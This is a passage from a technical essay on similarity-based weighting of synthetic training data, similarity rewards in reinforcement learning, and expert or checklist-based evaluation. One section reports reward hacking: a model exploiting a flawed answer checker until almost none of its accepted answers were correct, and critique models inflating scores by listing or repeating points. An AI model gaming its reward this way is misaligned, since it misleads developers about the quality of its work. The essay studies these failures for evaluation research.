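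The simplest remedy is a similarity filter. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) averages the embeddings of a few real examples of each class and keeps the generated examples with the highest cosine similarity to that average. This favours typical examples, just as averaging over a whole reference set does. *RAG-VisualRec* (2025), on film recommendation, instead trains a classifier to tell human plot summaries from generated ones and weights each generated summary by the odds that a human wrote it. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both, a summary with an 80% probability of being human-written gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and one with a 20% probability gets 0.25. The method caps the weights so that a few summaries can't dominate training.

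Too much resemblance defeats the purpose of generating new data, as *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) points out. If a generated example nearly repeats a real one, the model learns little from it. Kuo and colleagues therefore divide a measure of quality by a measure of redundancy. For a text *x* with label *y*, the weight is

$$w(x,y)=\frac{P_{\text{real}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{generated}}(y\mid x)}$$

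Each generated example's weight is the probability that a classifier trained on the small real set gives to its label, divided by the probability from a classifier trained on the generated set. If both probabilities are 0.9, the example is correct but routine, and its weight is 1. If they are 0.9 and 0.45, it is correct but unusual among the generated examples, and its weight is 2. If they are 0.2 and 0.8, it is likely a mistake, and its weight is 0.25.

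On the financial sentences, these weights raised accuracy from 77.4% to 82.1%, and a version that updated the denominator during training reached 82.7%. Without the denominator, accuracy was 81.4%, so most of the gain came from closeness to the real data and a smaller part from variety. Training on the full real set gave 84.7%.

A developer can also shift the embeddings of generated examples instead of weighting the examples. In *Chatting Up Attachment*, Soares, McCurdy and colleagues (2024) had language models simulate people answering a psychological interview, and trained classifiers on the answers to predict how people form emotional bonds. The simulated interviews lay in a different part of the embedding space from real ones. The researchers subtracted the average simulated embedding from each simulated interview's embedding and added the average real one. This preserves the distances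 between simulated interviews, and so their variety. With one type of classifier, the AUC on real interviews rose from 0.67 to 0.75, but the test set had only nine people, far too few to establish a gain of that size.

### A direct test of nearest-neighbour weights

Schindler and Ruz (2026), in *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, tested nearest-neighbour weighting. They sorted texts such as news items and text messages into categories, with only 10, 25 or 50 real examples of each category. A language model wrote three times as many new examples as they needed. They scored each one by its distance to the nearest real example, kept the closest and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. They then weighted each generated example by the square of its rescaled score and gave every real example a weight of 1.

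The main comparison was with SMOTE, an older method that creates new training points by interpolating between the embeddings of real examples. Soft weights scored 2.61 F1 points higher than SMOTE, averaged over the categories. SMOTE did slightly worse than using only the real examples, so soft weights improved on that baseline by about 2 points. They beat a hard cut-off by only 0.22 points, which could be chance.

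The method's advantage over SMOTE shrank from 4.89 points with 10 real examples per category to 0.76 points with 50. On a dataset with 77 categories, it did about 1 point worse than SMOTE, presumably because the categories were too close together for distance to separate them. The strictest filter, which combined several criteria, kept mostly near-duplicates of the real examples.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from filtering by similarity, because the main comparison did not include unfiltered generated examples. Part of the gain may come from having more text. Schindler and Ruz did test unfiltered examples in a second task, finding names of people, places and organisations in sentences. Unfiltered examples improved F1 by 8.40 points and filtered ones by 9.26, and the difference could again be chance. The main experiments also used the same encoder to filter the examples and classify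 the texts, which may favour the method, although other encoders mostly gave similar results.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested soft nearest-neighbour weights on long documents or on the web-scale text used to train large language models. The BETR researchers say they did not try softer weighting.

### Weighting by usefulness to the model

Generated examples can help a model most where real ones are sparse. Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* that models predicted more accurately in regions of the embedding space with many examples. Using embeddings to make the generated data more diverse improved results on several benchmarks. A filter that keeps only the generated examples closest to the real data would reduce this diversity.

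Another approach is to estimate directly whether an example will help. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, do this with gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its error on that example. If $g_{\text{real}}$ is the average gradient on real data, $g_x$ is the gradient on a generated example and η is the size of the training step, then training on the example lowers the error on real data by approximately

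$$\eta\,(g_{\text{real}}\cdot g_x)$$

Suppose $g_{\text{real}}$ is (1, 2). An example with gradient (2, 1) has a dot product of 4 and should help, while one with gradient (−3, 1) has a dot product of −1 and should hurt. Unlike a cosine, this score depends on the length of the gradient. An example that the model already handles well has a gradient near zero, so its score is also near zero, even if it is an exact copy of a real one. The score also changes as the model learns, whereas an example's similarity to the references stays the same.

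Wu and colleagues compared their method, FROST, with one that selects generated images from the clusters nearest to real images. Both methods discarded the same share of the images, about a quarter. FROST's accuracy was higher by 0.9, 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points with images from three generators. In two of the three cases, the similarity method did worse than using all the generated images.

They also trained a small language model to turn questions into database queries. The model got 65.7% of the queries right when FROST discarded 20% of the generated examples, compared with 64.8% with all of them and 57.1% with real data only. They did not test a similarity filter on this task, so only the image experiments provide evidence that usefulness is a better guide than resemblance.

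Training on the batches with the highest usefulness scores isn't always best either. In a short test, the highest-scoring batches of images improved the model faster at first, but after 30 training steps its accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for batches with moderate scores. The gradient predicts the effect of only one small step, and the step that looks best now may not lead to the best model later. FROST therefore keeps batches with moderate scores whole and removes individual examples only from batches that score unusually high or low.

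## Training a model to resemble human references

Filtering or weighting training documents by similarity does not change their text. With similarity as the reward, the model writes new texts during training and becomes more likely to write texts like those that scored well.

### Sample, score, adjust

A widely used training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It repeats three steps:

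1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A program scores each answer, here by comparing it with a reference.
3. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer *i*, and $\bar r$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantage is

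$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Developers usually limit the size of each update and penalise the model for moving far from its starting point.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with the four texts from the earlier invented example, which are the copy, the weak paraphrase, the better text and the off-topic text. The table gives their advantages, first with all four in the group and then without the off-topic text.

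| Answer | Quality | Similarity | Advantage, all four | Advantage, without the off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 7 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Weak paraphrase | 5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Better, reorganised text | 9 | 0.78 | 0.10 | −1.34 |
| Off-topic text | 1 | 0.30 | −1.66 | – |

While the model still writes off-topic answers, training on a similarity reward mainly discourages them and slightly encourages even the best answer. Once the model stops writing off-topic answers, the same reward strongly discourages the best answer. A similarity reward can therefore help a weak model and harm a stronger one, even with the same references.

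Some developers add the reference to the group, where it gets the highest possible similarity score. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) tried this with BLEU as the reward. Adding the reference improved speech translation but made the model worse at answering questions about speech.

Dividing by σ means only relative differences within the group matter. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do scores of 0.951, 0.949, 0.949 and 0.947. An encoder with a narrow range of cosines can still be used for training, but a difference of 0.002 that is mostly noise has as much effect as a real difference of 0.2. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant, Dr.GRPO, that omits the division, so small differences have small effects.

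### When the score becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being reliable once it becomes a target. Validation tests a metric on texts that people or models wrote without trying to score well on it, while reinforcement learning searches for texts that score well. A flaw that affects one text in a thousand during validation may affect most of the model's output after training, because the texts that exploit it get the highest rewards.

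*Multi-Reward Hacking* gives a formal definition of this risk. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward of a model π and $J^*(\pi)$ the average of what the developer really wants. The reward is hackable if there are two possible models, π and π′, with

$$J(\pi)<J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi)>J^*(\pi')$$

In the invented example, a model that always wrote the better text would average 0.78 for similarity and 9 for quality, while one that always copied the reference would average 1 for similarity and 7 for quality. Similarity is therefore hackable whenever the model could write something better than the reference.

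*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO against a flawed automatic checker. After only 320 sampled answers, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, up from 69.5%, but the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model already exploited the flaw in 56% of its answers before training, so GRPO only had to reinforce existing behavior. The checker did not measure similarity, but GRPO would likewise reinforce answers that exploit a flaw in a similarity score.

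In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, criticise them and pick the better one. They noticed that models often picked the right answer for bad reasons, so they also rewarded critiques that matched a human's. A language model, rather than an encoder, judged which points matched.

The researchers first rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. Recall had been the most accurate version of the score in a test on 49 critiques, where it matched the researchers' verdicts 94% of the time. When it was used as a reward, the model wrote more and more critiques, and its benchmark results fell even as the reward rose. If a human makes three points, a model that lists twenty, including those three, gets a recall of 1, even if the other 17 are wrong or trivial.

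Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also accounts for precision. In longer training runs, the model began to repeat the same critique. Suppose a human makes two points, and the model makes one of them along with three bad ones. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model repeats the good point six more times and the scorer counts each repetition as a match, precision rises to 7/10 and F1 to 0.58, above the 0.5 cut-off for a reward. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

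The repaired critique reward raised the average accuracy of one of the paper's models from 61.6% to 63.4% over seven sets of test results. (The paper reports 64.8%, but the seven results average 63.4%.) The model received the critique reward only if it also picked the right answer, and removing this condition lowered its accuracy.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) had a similar problem with a model that names the emotions in a video. The scorer ignored synonyms, so extra words didn't lower the score and might match the reference. The model therefore produced long lists. To fix this, the paper multiplied the reward by a length penalty.

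### Two experiments with opposite results

Two experiments from 2025 used similarity to references as the main reward for open-ended writing. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on about 29,500 prompts. The references came from three sources: answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, answers by an older OpenAI model, and web documents such as Wikipedia articles. In separate runs, they rewarded the models with ROUGE, BERTScore and two learned scores, PrefBERT and GRM. PrefBERT, their own small model, reads the reference and the answer together and was trained on 19,000 rated answers to predict quality ratings. GRM, a larger model, scores an answer without a reference.

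GPT-4 then rated answers to new prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, with access to the reference. Four members of the team also rated the 3B models' answers to a sample of 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Reward | 1.5B, GPT-4's rating | 3B, GPT-4's rating | 3B, human rating | 3B, average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
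| ROUGE | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

According to GPT-4, training on BERTScore made both models worse, and the 1.5B model much worse. The human raters saw no decline in the 3B model and did not rate the 1.5B model. BERTScore rose by 0.25 while the 3B model was training, so the model became more similar to its references without becoming noticeably better. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, it defined each one instead.

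The PrefBERT result shows that a score can use a reference without simply rewarding similarity to it. PrefBERT takes the same two texts as input as BERTScore but has learned which differences matter to raters. It has its own biases, though. The 3B model trained with it used headings, lists or similar formatting in 81% of its answers, up from 29%. When asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, the trained model described a technology entrepreneur, an answer Li and colleagues present as an improvement, although the starting model and a much larger model both described a film actor.

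The human ratings are only approximate. PrefBERT's overall average of 3.36 is lower than its average for each of the three sources, which cannot be right.

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) got good results from an even cruder reward, the word-overlap metric BLEU, which they used to train three models. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

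| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Direct imitation of the references, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| The developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Using BLEU as the reward raised the 7B model's score by about 10 points, nearly as much as the learned reward model did. Random rewards gave almost no improvement, so the gain came from the references and not just from the training procedure. But ordinary imitation, which trains the model to reproduce the references word by word, did at least as well on both Qwen models in the same number of steps. The references therefore contained useful information, but the experiment doesn't show that a similarity reward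 was the best way to use it.

Two members of the team also compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the 7B model. One judged the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 47.5%. In another test, which checked individual claims, the BLEU-trained model was more factual than the reward-model-trained one on two sets of questions and about equal on a third.

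### Why the results differ

The two experiments differed in many ways at once.

| | Li and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Already trained to follow instructions | Mostly without such training |
| References | Reddit answers, an older model's answers, web documents | 45% human-written, the rest by models such as ChatGPT |
| Prompts | About 29,500, not chosen for difficulty | The 5,000 hardest of 50,000 |
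| Answers per group | 4 | 8 |
| Judge | GPT-4, shown the reference | GPT-4.1 mini |

The choice of metric is probably not the reason. In a smaller run with 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues rewarded the 7B model with BERTScore, using five references per prompt, and it reached 44.2, the same score as with BLEU and five references.

The starting model is a better explanation. Before training, the 7B model sometimes failed completely. When asked for headlines about bio-energy, it returned unrelated computer code mixed with Korean. Moving such a model closer to any sensible answer improves it, as with the off-topic text in the invented example. Li and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which rarely fail like this. Their 3B starting model scored 39.6 on the benchmarks in *BLEUBERI*, while the untuned 3B model reached only 33.8 after BLEU training. For a stronger starting model,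 many differences from a reference may be improvements, but the reward still discourages them. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Chang and colleagues first fine-tuned their Llama model on 50,000 instruction examples, and BLEU training then raised its score by 3.1 points, slightly less than the untuned 3B Qwen model's gain of 3.7. They also report that fine-tuning the Qwen models before GRPO gave worse results than GRPO alone. But they did not try BLEU training on the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, the kind of model that Li and colleagues started from.

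The quality of the references mattered too. Chang and colleagues checked how often BLEU gave the higher score to the answer a human user preferred, using 889 pairs of chatbot answers. With five references from strong models, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time, close to the 76.7% for one learned reward model. With a single reference from a very small model, the rate was 60.9%, worse than the 65.1% from always choosing the longer answer.

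In the other experiment, the largest declines were on questions with Reddit references. BERTScore training lowered the 1.5B model's rating by 1.27 points on those questions and by about 0.4 on each of the other two sources. Similarly, direct imitation lowered the 3B model's rating by 1.71 points on the Reddit questions but by only 0.43 on those answered by the older OpenAI model. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the Reddit answers are casual, poor or wrong. But BERTScore training lowered the 3B model's rating by about 0.1 on each of the three sources, so poor Reddit answers don't explain all of that decline.

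Good references don't have to come from the strongest model. Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on 1,000 prompts with references from different sources, and it scored highest, 45.3, with their standard mix of human and machine answers. It scored 42.4 with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 41.9 with references from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

The model trained with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 34.6, almost the same as the untrained model, even though BLEU with Gemini's references had agreed with human users 69.5% of the time. Length is a likely cause. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, while the model could write at most 512 during training.

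Prompt selection explains part of the gain. Chang and colleagues chose prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. In another set of runs with 1,000 prompts each, training on the hardest prompts gave a score of 45.3, random ones 40.7 and the easiest 33.4, compared with 34.3 for the starting model. Random prompts still raised the score by more than 6 points, so selection alone can't explain why one experiment found a gain and the other a loss.

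The judge's preference for long answers distorts some comparisons. GPT-4 gave the GRM-trained model 3.99 for answers averaging 710 words, while people gave it 2.55. The BERTScore-trained model wrote slightly shorter answers than its starting model, which may partly explain the small drop in its GPT-4 ratings. In *BLEUBERI*, training with BLEU led to longer answers than training with the reward model for both Qwen models, so a similar bias may have raised the BLEU-trained models' scores.

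The difference in task seems less important, since both experiments used mostly short, open-ended answers. Small models may also be easier to damage. A random reward lowered the 3B model's score in *BLEUBERI* by 4.3 points but didn't harm the 7B model. Some of the 1.5B model's large decline under BERTScore could therefore have come from training on a reward that was only weakly related to quality.

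### Later results with embedding rewards

Other experiments with embedding rewards have also had mixed results. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) trained models to answer questions and explain their answers. Language-model judges preferred the version rewarded for embedding similarity, which had an Elo rating (a score based on pairwise contests) of 1554, compared with 1507 for the version rewarded for ROUGE and 1467 for the baseline. These ratings correspond to winning about 57% of contests against the ROUGE version and 62% against the baseline. But its answers were almost exactly as accurate as the ROUGE version's, at 58.1% against 58.0%.

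*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found no benefit from using BERTScore to choose training data. It trained a model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal representation of it, using pairs of better and worse attempts. Choosing the pairs by BERTScore barely changed BERTScore, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the content. Using a language-model judge to choose them for their gist or details substantially improved content scores but lowered BERTScore.

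Many developers now make similarity one of several rewards. *EAPO* (2026) combines word overlap and semantic similarity with a format check and a language-model judge. The relative weights of the rewards can matter. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a model to speak as film characters, with BERTScore as one of four rewards. When they raised BERTScore's weight from 1.0 to 1.2 and kept the others at 1.0, the score for staying in character fell from 70.5 to 67.3, close to the model's 66.5 before reinforcement learning. They suggest that too much emphasis on the final wording weakened the model's use of the scene. But each setting had only one training run, and such a large effect from a small change may be partly chance.

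The form of an embedding reward can also be changed to discourage generic text. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trains a model to write statements that summarise a group's consensus. If *x* is the embedding of the model's statement, *r* that of the reference and *m* the average embedding of 3,000 other statements, the reward is

$$R=2\,[\cos(x,r)-\cos(x,m)]$$

Suppose a vague statement and a specific one both have a cosine of 0.8 with the reference, but the vague one has a cosine of 0.75 with the average statement and the specific one has 0.5. The vague statement's reward is then 0.1 and the specific one's is 0.6. An ordinary cosine reward would be the same for both.

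A similarity reward can also score a sentence with the wrong meaning above a faithful paraphrase. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* uses cosine similarity so that paraphrases count as equally valid. It sets the threshold τ at the level the model reached before reinforcement learning. With τ at 0.7 and the gte-base encoder from Cao's polar bear example, the faithful paraphrase (cosine 0.82) would get a reward of 0.4, while the negated sentence (0.94) would get 0.8.

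Most of these experiments involve short texts. The models in *BLEUBERI* wrote at most 512 tokens per answer during training, and those trained with PrefBERT at most 1,024. Long articles would probably be harder. One wrong sentence in a hundred hardly moves a document's embedding, so it would barely change the reward. GRPO would also give every sentence in an article the same advantage, so training would make even an excellent section less likely if the article scored below average.

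### Loss of variety

Training that rewards the highest-scoring answers can also make a model's answers more alike. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a 70% probability to "yes" being the correct answer to a question. Ordinary imitation training encourages it to answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, but GRPO pushes it towards always answering "yes", because that earns the highest average reward.

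Training a model to resemble human references makes sense when there is one correct answer. It is less suitable for an essay that could work equally well as a narrative or as a list of arguments. If the reference is a narrative, narratives will tend to score higher, and the model may stop writing lists of arguments.

*BLEUBERI* reports that training with BLEU raised the 7B model's score on creative tasks from 51.3 to 66.7, close to the 67.2 it reached with the learned reward model. But the judge assessed one answer per prompt, so these scores don't show whether the model's answers became more alike. Training did make at least one opening more common. The 7B model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3B model 52%, although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency the models had picked up earlier.

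Evidence from related rewards suggests that training a model to resemble references could make its writing more formulaic. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) examines a reward for text to which a model trained on good writing assigns high probability. This reward favours common words and phrases, and the output becomes more formulaic. Embeddings may restrict wording less than word overlap does. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model's answers for resembling one another, and BERTScore produced about the same consistency of content as BLEU, with more varied wording.

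Some developers add a reward for variety. In role-playing, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewards differences in meaning within each group of answers, and the model lost variety more slowly than with ordinary GRPO. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) sorts the stories in a group into types and rewards an even spread, such as two stories of each type when there are eight stories and four types. Badly flawed stories get a fixed quality score of −1, which discourages the model from writing nonsense to add variety.

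## Other ways to judge text against human work

A similarity score can't rank a text above a copy of its reference or distinguish an improvement from a mistake. Several other methods can do at least one of these, and most still use some human work.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison | The task, a human text and a machine-generated one | The reader's choice | Slow, and style can reveal the author |
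| Checklist from expert work | The candidate and a list of requirements | The share of requirements met | Wrong content can meet a requirement |
| Reference-free metric or model judge | The task and the candidate | A grade | May favour length or machine style |
| Direct check | The candidate and a proof checker, test or source | Pass or fail | Covers only what someone can check |
| Corrected similarity | The candidate and one or more references | An adjusted score | Only as good as the correction |

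### Letting experts choose

In a blind comparison, an expert reads a human text and a machine-generated one without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. The result doesn't depend on how similar the two texts are, so the machine-generated text can be judged better than the human one.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, applied this to professional work. They recruited people from 44 occupations, ranging from law to nursing, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their jobs. Each task came with a document, spreadsheet or other product made by a professional, who took about seven hours on average to complete it. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human and machine versions.

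The headline figure is usually the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, which Epoch AI lists separately from the share it wins outright. Because ties count in the model's favor, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If experts called 20% of comparisons a tie, for example, it would win 40% and lose 40%, so its score would be 60%.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals' work. A poster on *GDPval* for the 2026 ICLR conference put the top model at about 74%. By April, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Similarity scoring could not have produced these results, because it measures how close a text is to the human version, not which of the two is better.

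This seems to conflict with Epoch's own trial, in which even newer models failed to meet the standard for its employees. But GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one precise request, while Epoch's tasks were often open-ended. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the request omitted some context. Beating one person's version of a document is also a different test from doing work an employer would accept.

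Experts judge presentation as well as substance. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt that told it to check its work more carefully, including the layout, removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Experts may also guess which text came from a machine. Patwardhan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

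The main drawback is that this method is too slow to score millions of training documents. Each comparison took over an hour, and the researchers collected nine per task for each model, or nearly 2,000 hours of expert work per model. Even then, two experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time.

Some newer versions keep the tasks but replace the experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) has a language model compare each machine-generated product with the professional's. The comparison is blind, and the researchers balance the order in which the two products appear. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* also drops the human work and compares models with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, although the next two models are within 10 points and the margin of error is about 26. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so a rating of 1866 means winning about 82%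 of comparisons with that model. The rating doesn't show how either model compares with a professional. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported an earlier version of this rating instead of wins and ties against people.

There is weak evidence that GDPval results predict what people find useful. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business use of its strongest models grew faster in the kinds of department where GDPval scores had improved more. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the margin of error runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship.

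### Questions that expert reports answer

Expert reports of the same kind tend to answer the same questions, even when they reach different conclusions. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap to build checklists for judging research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write a report. It starts with 3,079 Chinese financial reports that 64 institutions issued between January and September 2026, and sorts them into 99 types, such as studies of the operations and value of oil and gas producers. The median type has 30 reports.

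Language models then did most of the work of building a checklist for each type:

1. They extracted the questions that each report answered and matched equivalent questions across reports. The researchers dropped most questions that fewer than three reports addressed.
2. From the passages that answered a question, they worked out which results an answer should contain, leaving out company names and dates.
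3. They split each result into yes-or-no checkpoints and usually added a plausible substitute that should not count.

This produced 921 questions with 8,160 checkpoints. One question is which verifiable capabilities give an oil and gas producer an advantage over comparable firms, and whether the advantage can last. Of the 21 reports of this type, 14 addressed it, each for a different firm. A full answer has three results: capabilities with figures a reader can check, a comparison with named competitors on the same measures, and the conditions that would sustain or erode the advantage. A comparison with the industry average gets no credit for the second.

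These checkpoints don't require a particular conclusion. A report arguing that cheap reserves will protect a firm for decades can get full marks, and so can one arguing that the advantage will disappear in three years, as long as each compares the firm with its competitors and explains what its forecast depends on.

A result's score is the share of its checkpoints that the report passes, and a question's score $c_q$ is the average over its results. The score for the whole report is

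$$T=100\times\frac{\sum_q w_q c_q}{\sum_q w_q}$$

The weight $w_q$ is 10 for a question that most of the source reports address and 20 for a rarer one, because the researchers judged that rarer questions show more depth. Suppose a report on the oil and gas example passes every checkpoint for the first result, scores 0 on the second because it uses an industry average, and passes half of the checkpoints for the third. Its score for that question, which has weight 10, is (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5. If the only other question is a rarer one, on which the report scores 0.2, its total is 100 × (10 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.2) / (10 + 20) = 30.

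#### What one report leaves out

A developer who relies on a single reference also misses many of the questions on the checklists. A typical expert report covered about half of the questions on the checklist for its type (the median across types was 54%). Coverage was 73% for reports on individual companies and 33% for reviews of past events.

The researchers had based each agent's task on one expert report. When they scored the agents only on the questions that report answered, scores rose by 10.5 points on average. The ranking of the ten agents also changed. Its Kendall's τ with the full ranking was 0.60, so about 9 of the 45 pairs of agents switched order.

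Part of this would have happened with any report, because a single report mostly answers common questions and agents do better on those. When the researchers drew random questions with the same mix of common and rare ones, scores still rose by 5.6 points and τ averaged 0.74. The other 4.9 points may come from how they wrote the tasks, since a task based on a report is likely to steer agents towards that report's concerns. The change in ranking is weaker evidence. Its τ of 0.60 could be chance, since τ was 0.56 or lower in about one in twenty of the random draws.

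Using more reports helped considerably. The table gives averages for reports drawn at random from each type, so its first row differs slightly from the figures above.

| Expert reports used | Questions covered | τ with the full ranking | τ for as many random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In all of these tests, the researchers removed questions from finished checklists instead of writing new ones from one or three reports. New checklists might have been better or worse.

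#### Complete but wrong

A report can pass the checkpoints for a comparison even if it names unsuitable competitors and gets their figures wrong, because the score measures completeness and the model judges that apply it can't look anything up. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to measure validity separately, using ten general rules about faults such as overstated causes and missing steps in an argument.

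The attempt showed that validity is much harder to judge. Two model judges applied the checkpoints and the rules to the same reports. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.71 for the checkpoints but had a median of only 0.16 across the ten rules. For the rule on whether a source was qualified to support a claim, one judge found 341 violations and the other found 25, with only 8 in common. The researchers sensibly kept the rules out of the score.

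Even for completeness, the scores depend on the judge. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, got 59.5 from one judge and 50.6 from the other. The rankings were much more stable, with a τ of 0.87 between the judges. The only human check came from the paper's first author, a graduate student in finance, who agreed with the two judges on 74% and 72% of 300 checkpoints. Many of those checkpoints were chosen because the judges disagreed on them, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

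A deletion test gives better evidence that the score measures what it should. When the researchers removed every passage that answered a particular question, the average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other, while scores for unrelated questions barely changed. By contrast, cutting a section from a long article may hardly change its embedding, and the similarity score would not show what was missing.

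The checklists cover what experts usually do, so an analysis that nobody has done before earns no credit. But unusual additions don't lower the score, whereas they can in similarity scoring.

#### Guidance for a single task

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines a general checklist with expert advice on each task. The checklist has 101 requirements, based on 80 existing standards for reports, and applies to every report in the benchmark. For each of the 50 tasks, a specialist also listed what an adequate report should contain, as statements that a judge can check, and a second specialist reviewed the list.

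This guidance supplies knowledge that a model judge may lack, which can help it notice a subtle misinterpretation that a general rule would miss. But the guidance rests on the views of two specialists, so it omits any valid approach they both overlook. A typical question in *RubricAtlas* has support from 14 reports by nine institutions. The guidance also requires new expert work for every task, while a *RubricAtlas* checklist covers any firm of the same type. Han and colleagues found that current systems write plausible reports with citations, but the reports still have gaps in their logic and don't fully answer the request.

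### Metrics and judges without a reference

Building a checklist still takes expert work. A reference-free metric or a model judge can give a grade or a preference from only the task and the candidate. It can rate a candidate above anything people have written, and it costs far less than an expert. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 71%, but they don't consider it a full substitute for expert grading.

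Model judges have their own biases, which can replace the bias towards references. One persistent bias is towards length. In *RubricAtlas*, a report twice as long as another scored about 6 points higher with one judge and 4 points higher with the other. Some of this difference is probably deserved, because a longer report has room for more of the required analyses. Padding 30 reports with irrelevant or repeated text produced no clear gain, but the test was too small to rule out a gain of up to about 3 points. *RubricAtlas* did not test padding with empty remarks on the right subject, which a model is more likely to produce.

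Checkpoints limit the problem because each one concerns specific content. A judge that gives a single overall grade is less constrained, and GPT-4 gave high ratings to 710-word answers that people disliked. Model judges may also favour machine style. Tutone and colleagues tested one that gave every machine-generated story full marks for creativity, although readers liked the human stories about as much.

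A judge may also prefer text from its own model family. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models from different developers for AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of office work. A panel dilutes a bias that only one judge has, but not one that all the judges share. Suppose one judge picks its own family's text 60% of the time when two texts are equally good, and the other two judges have no preference. That family's text then gets about 53% of the panel's votes. But if all three judges pick the longer text 60% of the time, the longer text still gets 60% of the votes.

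The safest approach is to compare the judge's ratings with those of informed readers on the kind of text the judge will grade. That text should include good human work, to check whether the judge rates it too low.

### Checking the content

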